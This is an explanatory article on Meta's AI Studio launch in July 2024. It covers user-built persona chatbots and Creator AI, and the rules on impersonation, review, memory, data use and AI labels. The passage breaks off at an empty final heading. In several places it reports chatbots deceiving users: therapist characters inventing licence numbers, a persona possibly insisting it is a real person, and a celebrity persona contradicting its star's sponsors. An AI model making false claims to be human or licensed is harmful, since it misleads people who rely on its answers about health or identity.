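# Meta AI Studio: the July 2024 launch rules for user-built AI characters

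## From celebrity chatbots to a tool for everyone (September 2023 to July 2024)

AI Studio is a tool for building and sharing chatbots. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, opened it to users in the United States on 29 July 2024. Anyone could make an AI character, a chatbot with an invented persona. Instagram creators could also set up a Creator AI, which answers messages on their behalf. Meta published rules on what the characters could be and do, reviewed each character before its maker could share it, and labelled the chats as AI. People could build new characters until 10 August 2026.

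A persona chatbot runs on a general language model, a program trained on a huge body of text to produce plausible replies. The same model can serve as a tutor, a travel guide or a talking dog, depending mostly on the system prompt, a set of instructions in ordinary language that the software places ahead of the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. AI Studio ran on Llama 3.1, which Meta had released earlier that month. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper on the Llama 3 models, includes a sample prompt that turns the model into a cheerful meal planner for a family of two adults, three teenagers and two preschoolers. The planner is to cover two or three days at a time, assume three if the user doesn't specify, and use leftovers on the second day. Replacing this prompt with another produces a different chatbot without retraining the model.

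Models don't follow such prompts reliably without specific training, so Meta trained its model to do so. Annotators wrote their own system prompts, chatted with the model, and judged how well it kept to the prompt throughout the conversation. Meta used those judgments to train a second model that scores replies, to select good replies as further training examples, and to train the main model directly to favor the replies that annotators preferred. This training makes a persona steadier, but it can still slip in the middle of a chat.

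### Famous faces on invented people

Meta made its first big attempt at persona chatbots on 27 September 2023 at Connect, its annual developer conference. *Introducing New AI Experiences Across Our Family of Apps and Devices* (Meta, 2023) presented a general assistant called Meta AI and 28 characters with names, interests and backstories. It listed fourteen celebrities and influencers whose faces were used for some of the characters. Fortune (2023) quoted Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as saying of the celebrity characters that "this is about entertainment".

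The celebrities played characters with personalities made up by Meta. Kendall Jenner appeared as Billie, a "ride-or-die companion". Tom Brady was Bru, who argued about sports, and Paris Hilton was Amber, a partner for solving whodunnits. Snoop Dogg was a Dungeon Master. Each character had its own Instagram and Facebook profile, where users saw a famous face under an unfamiliar name.

The trouble with this showed after about a week. Sternlicht (2023), in *Meta's AI characters played by celebrities like Charli D'Amelio and Tom Brady*, tested several characters for Fortune before their general release. Charli D'Amelio became famous on TikTok and had a multi-year partnership with the coffee chain Dunkin'. Her character, Coco, was a "dance enthusiast". When an investor asked Coco for tips on a viral TikTok, it replied that it didn't do TikTok. When Fortune asked for its favourite Dunkin' order,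 it said coffee made it jittery. It also said it preferred Lululemon to the clothing brand D'Amelio had founded. When asked about Brady's own line of snacks, his character, Bru, favoured pizza and wings.

Coco was a different person from D'Amelio and the replies were in character, so nothing had really malfunctioned. Meta's spokesperson likewise told Sternlicht that people should see the celebrities as actors, and that the resemblance was limited and mostly physical. That seems a fair description of the product but a weaker defence, because an actor reads the script first and can refuse a line that insults a sponsor, while D'Amelio couldn't know what Coco would say next. Vickie Segar, who runs an agency that brokers deals between brands and influencers, said she would immediately end a contract with an influencer who claimed not to use the product. Meta had no easy fix. Teaching Coco about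 the Dunkin' deal would give Dunkin' free advertising, and blocking brand names could interfere with the star's own business.

A reporter made these spot checks on a handful of characters, so they don't measure how many ordinary users were puzzled. They do show why users would be puzzled, since the character with D'Amelio's face wrote as somebody else.

In the same announcement, Meta named AI Studio as the platform behind its characters and said it would open the platform to outsiders, "coders and non-coders alike", a plan that outlasted the celebrity chatbots. Businesses would get AIs for customer service, and creators would get AIs that extended their presence across Meta's apps. Creators would have to approve these AIs and control them directly.

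### A test, a launch and a closure

Meta began with creators. On 27 June 2024 Zuckerberg announced an "early test" in the United States on his broadcast channel, a one-way message feed on Instagram. The Verge's Jay Peters reported in *Instagram is starting to let some creators make AI versions of themselves* that the chatbots would appear mainly in Instagram messages, labelled as AI, and that Meta had built the first ones with the creators. The test also included some characters organised around an interest. Zuckerberg argued that people want to deal with many different people and businesses, so there should be many different AIs, which would be more compelling than "a single thing that people use".

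He had said much the same when he introduced the celebrity characters. Meta developed a few dozen personas itself in 2023, but by the summer of 2024 it proposed to have its users write them.

The general launch came on Monday 29 July 2024, the day Zuckerberg appeared with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at the computer graphics conference SIGGRAPH in Denver. According to Entrepreneur's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Calls Mark Zuckerberg’s Vision for the Future of AI a ‘Home Run Idea’* (2024), Zuckerberg told Huang that Meta wanted everyone who used its products "to basically create agents for themselves". Meta promised in its announcement, *Create Your Own Custom AI With AI Studio* (2024), that building one would take "no tech skills". TIME reported that some users got the features that Monday and that a broader release would follow over the coming weeks.

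AI Studio contained two products that are easy to confuse. The first was the AI character, which any user could make and which could be almost anything. Meta (2024) presented a guide to local dining customs by the chef Marc Murphy, a dog that hands out positive affirmations, a stress ball called Sammy, and What Lens Bro, which the photographer Angel Barclay used to help people choose a camera lens. The second was the Creator AI, which stood in for one real person. It was open to creators with professional accounts, drew on their own Instagram content, and answered common questions in their direct messages and story replies. Someone who messaged Violet Benson, one of the first creators with an AI, might therefore get an AI's answer to a message meant for her, whereas someone who opened a chat with What Lens Bro had chosen to talk to an AI character.

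Meta's announcement offered creators the option of building AI versions of themselves, while everyone else could build AI characters. Some early commentary blurred this distinction. The technology writer M.G. Siegler, in *RIP Meta's Celebrity AI Chatbots* (2024), took AI Studio to mean that anyone could now create a bot version of themselves.

Siegler's post was about the end of the celebrity characters, which did not last beyond launch week. The Information, a technology news site, broke the story that Meta had scrapped them less than a year after their debut. None had attracted much of a following compared with the celebrities' own accounts, and some users found them weird. Meta never released a second batch of characters, which was to include the adventurer Bear Grylls and the snowboarder Chloe Kim. According to The Information's report, as cited by Siegler, Meta's contracts covered the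 use of the celebrities' likenesses for two years. Business Insider's *Meta scraps celebrity AI chatbots after less than a year* (2024) put the reported payments to top creators at as much as $5 million.

Meta spokesperson Liz Sweeney told The Verge that the company had learned a lot from the characters and called AI Studio "an evolution", Peters reported in *Meta moves on from its celebrity lookalike AI chatbots*. That may be true, but the characters' small followings are the likelier reason for the change, since companies don't usually drop likenesses they have licensed for another year when things are going well.

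Meta kept at least one of the characters and removed only the celebrity's face. TechRadar's *Meta’s celebrity AI avatars go from celeb status to no-shows* reported that users could still chat with Bru on some of Meta's apps, where a computer-generated man in a football jersey had replaced Brady. Bru could continue without Brady because a persona is mostly text. Some of the other profiles Meta had made also remained, and 404 Media later found that their chat function still worked.

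When Meta created the characters itself, it decided what each one was like and signed contracts with the celebrities whose likenesses it used. AI Studio users had no such contracts and could enter any name, so safety limits now had to come from published rules, the review of new characters, and whatever restraint Meta had trained into the model.

### Building a character, step by step

Meta's *AI Studio Handbook* (2024), an eighteen-page guide released with the launch, gives the clearest picture of how much users could shape a character. One of its examples is Mr. Know-it-Ball, an older basketball expert who wants to "nerd out" on the game and its history. The guide shows only part of this character, so some of what follows fills in how a user would create him.

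The maker starts from a template or a blank page. PetaPixel's *Instagram Now Lets You Create an AI Version of Yourself* (2024) showed two of the app's templates, a horror movie fan and a mixed martial arts enthusiast, each above a button for customising it. A template comes with a description, but a maker who starts from a blank page has to write one that covers who the character is and what it does. For Mr. Know-it-Ball, a sentence about an ageing basketball obsessive who knows a lot of trivia would be enough. Meta advised beginners to rewrite a template and told everyone that more detail gives better results.

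The software uses that description to generate a name, a tagline and four candidate avatars, the profile pictures that other users will see. The maker can change any of them. Meta advised keeping names and taglines to one to five words, though a few pages later its guidance for taglines is five or six. It also recommended describing the avatar in detail. Instead of "a basketball expert", Meta suggested asking for a man in his seventies in an old-school jersey, standing in front of a chalkboard covered in plays. The picture could be photorealistic, or it could look like claymation or a Renaissance painting.

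So far the maker may have written a single sentence. The real work happens in a tab called Knowledge, which has three text fields. The software has filled them in from the first description, and the maker is supposed to rewrite them:

- The **description** states what the character is, now in its full form. One example is a "psychedelic art generator who sounds like a 1960s flower child".
- The **instructions** set out how it behaves: its vocabulary, the length and layout of its replies, whether it uses slang or emoji. Meta wanted these blunt, with no "please" or "thank you".
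- The **example responses** are pieces of sample dialogue for the model to imitate. If Mr. Know-it-Ball is to sound gruff, this is the place to show him being gruff, and since he poses as an expert, the facts in the samples ought to be right.

Meta did not explain in the guide how these fields reach the model, but they look much like a system prompt divided into labelled boxes. Makers could also use the instructions field to put subjects off limits. The sample wording is "You REFUSE to discuss cryptocurrency", and a maker could reinforce it with an example response in which the character changes the subject. Like the rest of the persona, this steers the character through text, so the capitalised REFUSE makes a refusal much more likely but doesn't block the word as a filter would.

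A test chat runs next to the fields, so the maker can change a line and see the effect immediately. A reporter for Fast Company Middle East built a bot that favored Middle English and found that the process worked smoothly, though the bot's language wasn't perfectly accurate to the period. The reporter compared the result to ChatGPT "with a few extra steps", which is roughly accurate as a technical summary.

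A second tab covers how conversations start and what else the character can do. The welcome message is the character's opening line, one or two sentences long. Mr. Know-it-Ball's begins "You think you know basketball, eh?" and goes on to bet that the user can't stump him. Below it the maker adds prompts, short suggestions that a user can tap instead of thinking of something to write. His is "LeBron or Jordan?", a debate that, as Meta noted, isn't ending soon. Prompts should suggest only things the character can do. For example, a prompt asking for an animated video of a basketball game on Mars would be a bad choice, because the characters couldn't make videos.

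Every character came with image generation and long-term memory switched on. Characters produced pictures on request, and the software stored details that users mentioned about themselves and brought them up in later chats. Users could view or erase these details only if they knew the right command to type. This hardly matters for a basketball pedant. In the same guide, though, Meta also suggested a personal adviser that gives people "a space to just vent or get support", and there it matters more because people often say private things when they vent.

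Makers could add two more features. Dynamic image generation let the character send pictures without being asked, which suits games and storytelling. Search, still in beta, let the character use information from the web and share links. Meta recommended search for characters about sports or trends. Mr. Know-it-Ball, for example, would need it to talk about last night's game.

The last choice was the audience, which could be "Only Me", "Close Friends" or "Everyone". With "Everyone", the maker could also decide whether strangers could find the character on Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, and whether it would appear on the maker's Instagram profile. Either way, the character carried the name of the maker's Instagram account. A maker who kept Mr. Know-it-Ball private could simply start talking to him. For the two wider settings, pressing "Publish" sent the character to Meta's review queue.

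## What a character could be and say: the rules at launch (July 2024)

Meta checked each character in the queue against rules spread over several documents. In its launch announcement, Meta mentioned the rules in one sentence, promising "policies and protections in place to keep people safe". The details were on a separate policies page linked from the Handbook, and two older sets of rules also applied.

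| Document | Whom it bound | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AIs Terms of Service | Makers and people chatting | Forbidden uses of Meta's chatbots, reliance on their answers, data |
| Community Standards (on Instagram, the Community Guidelines) | Everyone who posts or sends messages | Hate speech, harassment and other harmful content |
| AI Studio policies | Makers | Whom a character could imitate and what it could do |
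| AI Studio Handbook | Nobody | Advice on building a good character |

A maker could ignore every tip in the Handbook and still publish. The other three documents all applied at once, so a character that passed one could still fail another. For example, an Instagram user can run a Harry Potter fan account, but the AI Studio policies ruled out a Harry Potter chatbot. Meta's *AI Disclosures* (2024), dated a week before the launch, also supplemented the AI terms, but they cover only a separate feature that makes pictures of the user. The user has to promise that the uploaded photos show nobody else.

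To illustrate the rules, suppose a nursing student builds Florence, a character that imitates Florence Nightingale, the founder of modern nursing, and talks about the Crimean War and hospital hygiene. He writes the description and instructions himself, picks a photorealistic avatar in Victorian dress, and wants to share Florence with everyone.

In a 2024 filing with California's attorney general, Meta described the Community Standards and Community Guidelines as global rules that define what people may do on Facebook and Instagram. Meta wrote them for people's posts, but they apply easily to most of Florence. The student chooses the name, tagline, avatar and welcome message, and strangers see them, much as they see a profile. A tagline that insulted an ethnic group would break the rules just as a post would. The rules fit the instructions less neatly, because the people chatting don't normally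 see them and a hateful instruction does its harm through the replies it produces.

Instagram also told users on a help page that their own messages to AIs must follow the Community Guidelines and the Terms of Use. Someone who sends Florence a threat has therefore broken the rules, even though Florence is not a person.

### Who answers for a reply

Florence's replies are harder to classify because Meta's model writes almost everything after the student's welcome message. Meta's *Generative AI System Card* (2023), a public explainer on its text models, describes several steps between a message and its reply. Software first scans the user's message for harmful or offensive words. The model then generates a response, and further processing may choose the most suitable one or apply more safety measures. The same message can get a different reply the next time. The student has no field for adjusting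 these checks and can't approve a reply before it goes out.

The Consumer Federation of America's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025), a complaint to state attorneys general, licensing boards and the Federal Trade Commission, argued that the companies are responsible for what characters say. It said that makers directly control only a character's opening greetings and the responses written in advance for certain situations.

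The federation had tried this on Character.AI, a rival service. Its testers built a trauma therapist character and specified in its details that it was unlicensed. When they asked about credentials, the character claimed a North Carolina licence and gave a number, which the state's social work board had no record of. This was one chat on another company's model, so it can't show how often Meta's characters did the same, but it does show that a character can claim a licence even when its maker has specified that it has none.

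The legal question is whether a chatbot's replies are covered by Section 230, an American law that shields online services from liability for content that other people provide. The federation argued that they aren't, because the company itself helps to create them. Evelyn Douek, who studies the regulation of speech at Stanford Law School, similarly said that letting a user post troubling content is different from producing it. She was quoted in Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025), a report on Meta's internal standards for chatbot content. Neither argument is a court ruling. In May 2025 a judge let a lawsuit against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide go forward, without deciding its outcome.

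It makes sense to divide the blame by cause. If the student instructs Florence to pose as a practising doctor, he has broken the rules and should answer for it. If he writes a harmless history tutor and the model invents a cure, the mistake is Meta's, because Meta trained the model and runs the checks. Meta's own terms put much of the risk on the person chatting. The article *You Can Now Use Meta AI on Instagram and Facebook* quoted this line from them: "You should not rely upon outputs for any purpose".

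### Whom a character could imitate

No copy of the AI Studio policies from July 2024 has turned up. The fullest accounts date from January 2025, when NBC News reported on characters that broke the rules and two outlets summarised the rules along with NBC's findings. This section therefore describes the policies as of January 2025. Their general outline may well date from the launch, but Meta may have changed the exact wording in the six months between.

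According to Futurism, Meta banned all impersonation of living people, while ARPU's *Meta's AI Chatbot Tool Abused to Create Bots Depicting Hitler* says it banned depicting real people without their consent. Only the second rule would let the student build a character of his favourite lecturer if she agreed. The consent version seems more likely, because Meta was inviting creators to make AIs of themselves, but neither account explains how a maker would prove consent.

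Neither mentions parody. According to Tech Edition (2025), Meta said in August 2025 that the rule banned direct impersonation of public figures but allowed clearly labelled parody. It is unknown whether that exception existed at launch.

Users could base a character on a real person who had been dead for at least 100 years. Florence Nightingale, who died in August 1910, qualified easily. Franz Kafka died on 3 June 1924, reaching the limit eight weeks before AI Studio opened, so he qualified at launch if the clause was already in the rules. Marie Curie, who died in 1934, would not qualify until 2034. The reason for the limit was probably legal. Some American states let heirs control the commercial use of a dead person's name and face, for 70 years after death in California and for 100 in Indiana. A 100-year limit would protect Meta from most such claims without requiring reviewers to work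 out which state's law applied.

The clause protected the recently dead from imitation but did not require characters to be accurate. None of the reported clauses required Florence's opinions to match Nightingale's.

Meta barred religious figures and religious leaders, even those long dead. ARPU gave Jesus Christ and Muhammad as examples. Florence should pass this rule too, because although the Church of England commemorates Nightingale every August, people know her as a nurse and a reformer. Joan of Arc would be a harder call, since she was a military commander who later became a Catholic saint. A reviewer would have to decide whether the character was a military or a religious figure, and the published summaries don't include a test for this.

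The rules banned fictional characters that somebody owned. Futurism described these as characters from copyright-protected films, books and video games, while ARPU described them as trademarked characters. Harry Potter is banned under either wording, but some older characters are not. The 1928 version of Mickey Mouse came out of American copyright on 1 January 2024, but Disney still has trademarks in Mickey, so he would be allowed under Futurism's wording but not ARPU's. The student can use Florence Nightingale as long as he works from history. If he copied her dialogue and costume from a recent film, he would be using a character that belongs to the studio.

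Meta also excluded known terrorists, mass murderers and hate groups, along with what Futurism called "other violent or explicit figures and topics". This rule and the 100-year rule both exclude Adolf Hitler, but only this one would still exclude him after 2045, a century after his death. It may also exclude Genghis Khan, who died almost eight centuries ago and whose armies killed enormous numbers of people, though plenty of history teachers would want to use him. The summaries include no criteria for distinguishing conquest from mass murder.

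The words "violent topics" could cause trouble for a Florence Nightingale tutor, because her best-known work was in a military hospital full of wounded and dying soldiers. The tutor could hardly teach that history without mentioning amputation or infection. Presumably Meta meant to stop characters built around gore, not to keep war out of history lessons, though a cautious maker might have left the worst details out of the character's description.

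### Sensitive subjects and professional advice

The Community Standards, the AI Studio policies and the software checks on messages and replies limited conversation whatever the maker wrote. Makers could set other limits themselves. Meta's Handbook recommended a list of "topics to avoid", meant to help with "partnerships/sponsorships and sensitive cultural/social issues". Creators could also set such a list for their own AIs.

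A chef with a cookware sponsor could stop a character from discussing rival cookware, and a comedian could keep one out of an argument about religion. Both restrictions protect the maker's interests at least as much as the user's. The student might tell Florence to refuse questions about modern politics, or leave the list empty and publish anyway. Meta didn't require makers to list self-harm, medicine or any other subject on which a bad answer could hurt someone; its own safeguards were supposed to deal with those.

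Florence gets into difficulty with medicine because people will ask a famous nurse about their health. Meta's AI terms placed the restrictions on the person asking. The version quoted in *You Can Now Use Meta AI on Instagram and Facebook* warned users against using outputs to inform professional advice or decisions about medicine, finance, law or pharmaceuticals. The version that the Consumer Federation of America consulted in May 2025 forbade users to "solicit professional advice", including medical, financial and legal advice, or to deceive or mislead others. The complete July 2024 terms haven't been found, so it isn't clear whether the ban on asking applied at launch or only the warning against relying on the answer.

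Taken literally, the May 2025 wording means that someone who asks Florence about a rash has broken a contract with Meta. The same sentence also covers anyone who would "allow others" to use an AI in that way, which could include the student who published Florence. But the clause restricts only people, so it doesn't stop the character from answering, and someone worried about a rash is unlikely to read the terms first. A better rule would have required health characters to refuse to diagnose and to send the user to a doctor. Without such a rule, the student can choose whether to write that instruction himself.

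Somantix Ledger's *Meta Adjusts Global AI Terms* reported in 2026 that Meta had deleted "psychological" from the kinds of advice users may not solicit, leaving medical, financial and legal. The word is also missing from the May 2025 quotation, so Meta apparently added it at some point and then removed it, unless the American and global versions of the terms differed.

The personal advisers that Meta suggested in the Handbook came close to psychological support. Meta named two characters, Philosibot and Chat Noir, as examples to follow. Its sample description for a character built from scratch came from Cozy World, an AI that told calm guided stories. According to the description, the stories were for "distracting you from anxiety" and lifting the user's mood with mindfulness and roleplay.

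Meta didn't strictly contradict itself, because a soothing story isn't therapy and complaining to a chatbot about a bad day isn't soliciting professional advice. But a maker who read those pages and built a kindly listener for anxious people would have done what Meta suggested, and some of its users would then ask the kind of question the terms told them not to ask. A chat has no obvious point at which support turns into treatment. 404 Media's *Instagram's AI Chatbots Lie About Being Licensed Therapists* described user-made therapists that, by April 2025, were inventing their own licence numbers.

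### The review queue

The student could keep Florence on "Only Me" and test it for weeks without Meta reviewing it. Only the two wider settings required approval. One of them was "Close Friends", a list that each Instagram user picks, so even a character shared with five people needed approval.

In January 2025 a spokesperson said that Meta was improving its detection to prevent the "creation and publication" of characters that broke its policies. Since this included creation, Meta seems to have thought the policies applied to private characters too, despite that exemption. However, the Handbook has no review step for private characters, and a forbidden persona usually does less harm if only its maker can talk to it.

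Meta notified makers when a character went live. The Handbook told makers whose characters failed review only to read the policies page. It gave no expected waiting time or route of appeal, and didn't specify whether people or software did the reviewing. Futurism described the checks as "purportedly human-monitored", but the spokesperson's mention of detection measures suggests at least some automation. Meta probably used both, since no company would want people to review every character, however trivial.

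Editing worked differently from first publication. If the student added a paragraph about Nightingale's use of statistics and republished, the earlier Florence stayed available until the new version was approved. Without this second approval, a maker could have gotten a harmless nurse approved and then rewritten it as a pop star or a dictator.

The approval step could also delay fixes. If the student found that Florence was giving out dosages and added an instruction to stop, the faulty version would keep talking to people until Meta approved the change. That delay might matter for a nurse, though it hardly matters for a basketball trivia bot, and the student would do better to make Florence unavailable in the meantime if he could.

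The larger weakness was that a review couldn't cover what a character would say later. A reviewer could read Florence's name, description, instructions and sample dialogue, and chat with it for a few minutes, but couldn't read the thousands of replies it would go on to write to strangers. Under the impersonation rule, for example, a reviewer could reject a character that called itself Taylor Swift. But Meta had warned in its system card that its models sometimes produce falsehoods such as "claiming to be a real person", so Florence could pass every check and still insist, late in a long conversation, that it was a real nurse in Leeds.

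Once a character was published, Meta relied more on users. The Instagram help page said they could press and hold a message to mark it as a good or bad response. By January 2025 Meta was also telling them to report characters that might break the rules. Relying on users works for an obvious fake celebrity but less well for a false, comforting answer, because the person who receives it has no reason to complain.

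### What happened to the messages

When Meta introduced its own AI characters, Clark (2023), a director of product management at the company, wrote in *Privacy Matters* that the AIs might keep what people shared in order to personalise their answers "in that conversation". AI Studio's long-term memory lasted beyond a single conversation, so if a user told Florence about a new diagnosis, Florence might ask about it the next week.

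Typing "/saved-details" showed what the character had stored, and "/reset-ai" deleted it. "/reset-all-ais" cleared the chat history held by every AI. In the system card, Meta said only that these resets delete the AI's "copy" of the history. That description doesn't mention messages Meta had already used for training.

The Instagram help page told users that Meta might use their messages to AIs to improve the model, and might share messages and general information, such as the user's region, with "trusted partners" to get better results. Clark gave search providers as an example. He also disclosed that both people and automated tools reviewed interactions, partly to reduce the chance that a model would repeat someone's personal information to somebody else. A person at Meta might therefore read a diagnosis that a user had shared with a character.

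The help page is undated, but Meta probably wrote it before AI Studio opened, because it describes character profiles as "managed by Meta", which fits the company's own 2023 characters better than user-built ones. It still gives the clearest statement on encryption. The page stated that chats with AIs are not end-to-end encrypted, a protection that lets only the devices at either end of a conversation read the messages. These chats could hardly have it in the ordinary sense, because the AI runs on Meta's computers. The difference is easy to miss on WhatsApp, where chats with AIs appear alongside personal chats between people, which are end-to-end encrypted by default.

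On its help page, Meta asked users to think before typing a name, address, email or phone number, and in its AI terms it told them not to share anything they didn't want the AIs to keep and use. This advice is reasonable for someone asking Florence about the Crimean War, but it's much harder to follow with a character that invites people to vent.

Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024) reported in November 2024 that Meta was limiting people's ability to refuse the use of their information for AI. Meta also trained on public Facebook and Instagram posts. Clark's post had said that Meta did not use private messages between friends and family. Meta did not add the exception for messages that someone in the chat shared with an AI until November 2025, when it called the change a clarification. Meta could later also use what people told the AIs to help decide which advertisements they saw,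 according to Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*.

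## Labels, Creator AI and the first reactions (June to August 2024)

Few people read a chatbot's terms before they type to it, so users had to learn what they were talking to mostly from a few words and icons on the screen.

Meta's June test of AI chatbots on Instagram began with about 50 creators and a small percentage of users, according to Swipe Insight's *Meta Tests User-Created AI Chatbots on Instagram with New AI Studio Tool* (2024). The creators included the meme account Wasted and the technology creator Don Allen Stevenson III, as ETCentric's *Meta Testing AI Chatbots for Instagram Created by Its Users* reported. Peters wrote that a user who tapped "Message" on such a creator's profile saw the creator's name with "AI" in front of it and, at least for the time being, a "beta" tag after it. A notice at the top of the chat explained that AI generated the messages and that "some may be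 inaccurate or inappropriate", he reported. Social Media Today also noticed a stars icon on the message tab. It thought that users should be able to tell they weren't talking to the account holder, but didn't sound sure.

At the July launch, Meta promised that responses from Creator AIs would be "clearly labeled" and pointed users to a Message button with a sparkle icon, which appeared only in the mobile app. Fast Company Middle East's *Instagram owned real friendships. Its new AI chatbots encourage fake ones* describes a chat opened with Violet Benson's AI a few days after the launch. The chat still carried the warning about inaccurate or inappropriate messages, and Instagram also gave notice that Benson herself could technically read the thread at any time. The launch reports mention neither the "AI" before the name nor the beta tag, although Meta still listed Creator AI as a "US Beta"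 on its product page.

There is less evidence of labels on AI characters. Meta made its promise to label responses in the Creator AI part of the announcement. But it also told The Verge's Alex Heath that AI profiles were clearly labelled everywhere they appeared, according to his launch report, which Kataeb reprinted as *Instagram Starts Letting People Create AI Versions of Themselves*. A screenshot of What Lens Bro in PetaPixel includes a note about AI-generated messages.

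| What the user saw | Creators' AIs, June test | Creator AI, July launch | AI characters, July launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI" before the name | Yes | Not reported | Not reported |
| "Beta" tag after the name | Yes | Not reported | Not reported |
| Stars or sparkle icon | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
| Note that AI generates the messages | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Warning of inaccurate or inappropriate messages | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
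| Notice that the creator can read the chat | Not reported | Yes | Not reported |

Reporters wrote far more about Creator AI than about the chat screens of AI characters, so a mark listed as "not reported" may still have existed. All these marks applied to chats, unlike the "AI-generated profile" label for whole accounts that Android Central's *Is it AI?* described in August 2026.

### Could a creator remove the label?

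Creators almost certainly could not switch off the label on Creator AI's replies. Meta described several settings for Creator AI at launch, and none of them did this. This is an inference from Meta's silence, but later evidence supports it. *How to Create a Custom AI on Instagram with Meta AI Studio*, a guide updated in July 2026 by Inro, which sells software for automating Instagram messages, described the replies as "always" labelled.

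Meta may once have considered dropping the label. In *Instagram influencers as chatbots?*, published in The New York Times in April 2024, Maheshwari and Isaac (2024) cited two people who knew about the plans and reported that the messages would "at least initially" disclose that AI had generated them. The phrase leaves room for a later version without disclosure, though nothing suggests that Meta released one.

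A creator could remove the label only by switching off the AI's replies or answering in person. Answering in person makes labelling harder. According to *Instagram Auto Reply* (Ramonov, 2026), by 2026 the AI paused when a creator joined a chat and resumed later. If it already worked that way at launch, a single thread could hold messages from both Benson and her AI. A notice at the top wouldn't show which messages were hers, so each AI reply would need its own label.

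### Labels, disclaimers and the chatbot's own answer

People can learn that they are talking to a machine from a label in the interface, a disclaimer about accuracy, or the chatbot's answer when they ask whether it is human. These safeguards work differently and can contradict one another.

The app's code puts the "AI" label next to a chatbot's name, and nothing anyone types can change that. The disclaimer is also fixed text, but it is about reliability. When a user asks whether the chatbot is human, however, the language model writes the answer, just as it writes a recipe or a joke.

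If someone asks Mr. Know-it-Ball, the basketball expert from Meta's Handbook, whether he's a real person, the model bases its answer on his description, his instructions, the sample dialogue and the chat so far. If the maker has followed Meta's advice, nearly all of that text portrays a gruff old fan, so the reply that fits it best is something like "real enough to remember when shorts were short". Meta had also trained its model to keep to a persona. It may have trained the model to admit to being an AI too, but the two kinds of training would then conflict, and the answer could vary from one chat to the next.

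A maker could add an instruction such as "If anyone asks, say that you are an AI", which would make an honest answer more likely but not guarantee it. Meta didn't suggest this in the Handbook, and the two sample welcome messages there, for Mr. Know-it-Ball and a creative coach called Joy, don't mention AI. The closest advice, to "be honest about what your AI can do", was about promoting a character without exaggerating its abilities.

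The disclaimer doesn't correct a false answer either. It applies equally to every message, so a user can't learn from it that the basketball trivia is right but the claim to be human is wrong. A false answer from a Creator AI would be easier to believe, because the chat is under a real person's name and Instagram has just told the user that this person might be reading.

Even a labelled chat could get personal. Benson's AI told Fast Company's reporter which Korean dramas she liked best, and that her father had taught her chess when she was five. The reporter knew this was an imitation but still found it "notably creepier" than a bot inspired by a celebrity. The other main hands-on account, Gizmodo's *You Can Now Create and Befriend Obnoxious AI Personas on Instagram*, welcomed the labels because they would keep audiences from being deceived. Neither reporter described asking a chatbot whether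 it was human. Only later tests revealed chatbots that claimed to be real people.

### How Creator AI worked

Creator AI required a professional account, the kind that businesses and individual creators use. Tech.co's *Meta Launches Tool to Create Digital AI Doppelgängers* reported that business accounts would get it first. An ordinary user can switch to a professional account for free in the settings, so the requirement kept out fewer people than the gradual rollout did. Fast Company's reporter tried to make a Creator AI and couldn't find the option.

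The creator began by choosing what the AI would draw on. RouteNote, a music distributor that works with Meta, listed the sources, each with its own tick box:

- posts, Reels and comments
- Stories and highlights, including archived Stories
- broadcast channels
- posts on Threads, Meta's text-based social network

The model worked with text, so it presumably used post captions and transcripts of speech in Reels. In April, Maheshwari and Isaac had reported that creators could also select their direct messages, but RouteNote's list doesn't include these. Leaving them out was sensible, because a private conversation also belongs to the other person, and an AI that learned from one fan's messages might repeat them to another.

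Fast Company's reporter gathered from Meta's terms that the AI also searched third-party websites for information about the creator, beyond the sources the creator had ticked. The AI of a creator who ticked only "Reels" might therefore repeat an old error from a fan site.

Creators could add facts about themselves, links they wanted the AI to share, and topics to avoid. A make-up artist might enter her skin type and a link to her favourite brand, and rule out questions about her divorce. Creators could then test the AI in private, and Meta advised them to ask it whatever fans were likely to ask.

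Creators could turn automatic replies on or off in the professional dashboard, Instagram's control panel for their accounts. They could also choose who got the replies, for example only people they didn't follow, so that the AI wouldn't reply to most friends and colleagues. By September 2026, according to Ramonov, the choices were people the creator didn't follow, followers the creator didn't follow back, or a hand-picked list.

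Reports differed on where the AI would reply. Heath and PetaPixel wrote that it could respond to comments on the creator's account, but Meta's announcement mentioned only direct messages and replies to Stories. Maheshwari and Isaac had described replies to comments as a future possibility, and according to Inro's guide, the AI still couldn't reply to comments in 2026, so Heath was probably describing a feature that Meta hadn't released.

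Once the AI was live, the dashboard showed how many accounts it had engaged with, how many messages it had sent and how much content it had shared. RouteNote thought these figures would reassure creators that their AI wasn't "going AWOL", but they didn't show whether its answers were good or whether it had, for example, invented a discount code. To find out, a creator would have to read the threads. Inro's guide says that makers see only totals and no transcripts, but that seems to describe the statistics page, since creators could open the chats in their own inboxes. Still, someone who adopts an AI because they can't keep up with their messages is unlikely to read all of its replies.

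### Imitation by consent

Violet Benson's Creator AI chatbot uses her name and face and tells her childhood stories. Meta's impersonation rule was meant to prevent such chatbots when the person had not consented, but this one was acceptable because Benson set it up herself. Tech.co summarised Meta's usage policy at launch as allowing users to create AI versions only of themselves. That is stricter than the consent rule ARPU described in January 2025, because the nursing student's lecturer would have to make the chatbot herself, and her consent alone would not be enough.

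This arrangement also gave Meta a simple way to establish consent. The creator builds the AI while logged in to the account it will answer for, picks the material and turns on the replies. By 2026 creators also had to accept separate Creator AI Terms. But a login proves control of an account without proving identity. An assistant who runs a singer's Instagram, or someone who had stolen the password, could set up her AI without her consent.

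Creators who agreed to be imitated hadn't agreed to every sentence the AI would write. Some of the creators Maheshwari and Isaac wrote about were hesitant because the AI might say things on their behalf that they didn't agree with. Creators could reduce that risk with the list of topics, but approving each reply would have used up the time the AI was supposed to save.

The creator's consent also does not resolve the problem for the fan. Alfaro, in *Instagram Creators Will Be Able to Chat With All Their Followers*, a version of a Spanish article by Javier Pastor, contrasted Creator AI with the companion app Replika, whose users know from the start that they are choosing a chatbot. A fan who writes to a creator hopes the creator will reply, and the label discloses that a bot has answered only after the fan has written. This objection is stronger for a fan who replies to a Story on impulse than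 for one who taps a button with a sparkle icon and reads the notice before writing.

### The first reactions

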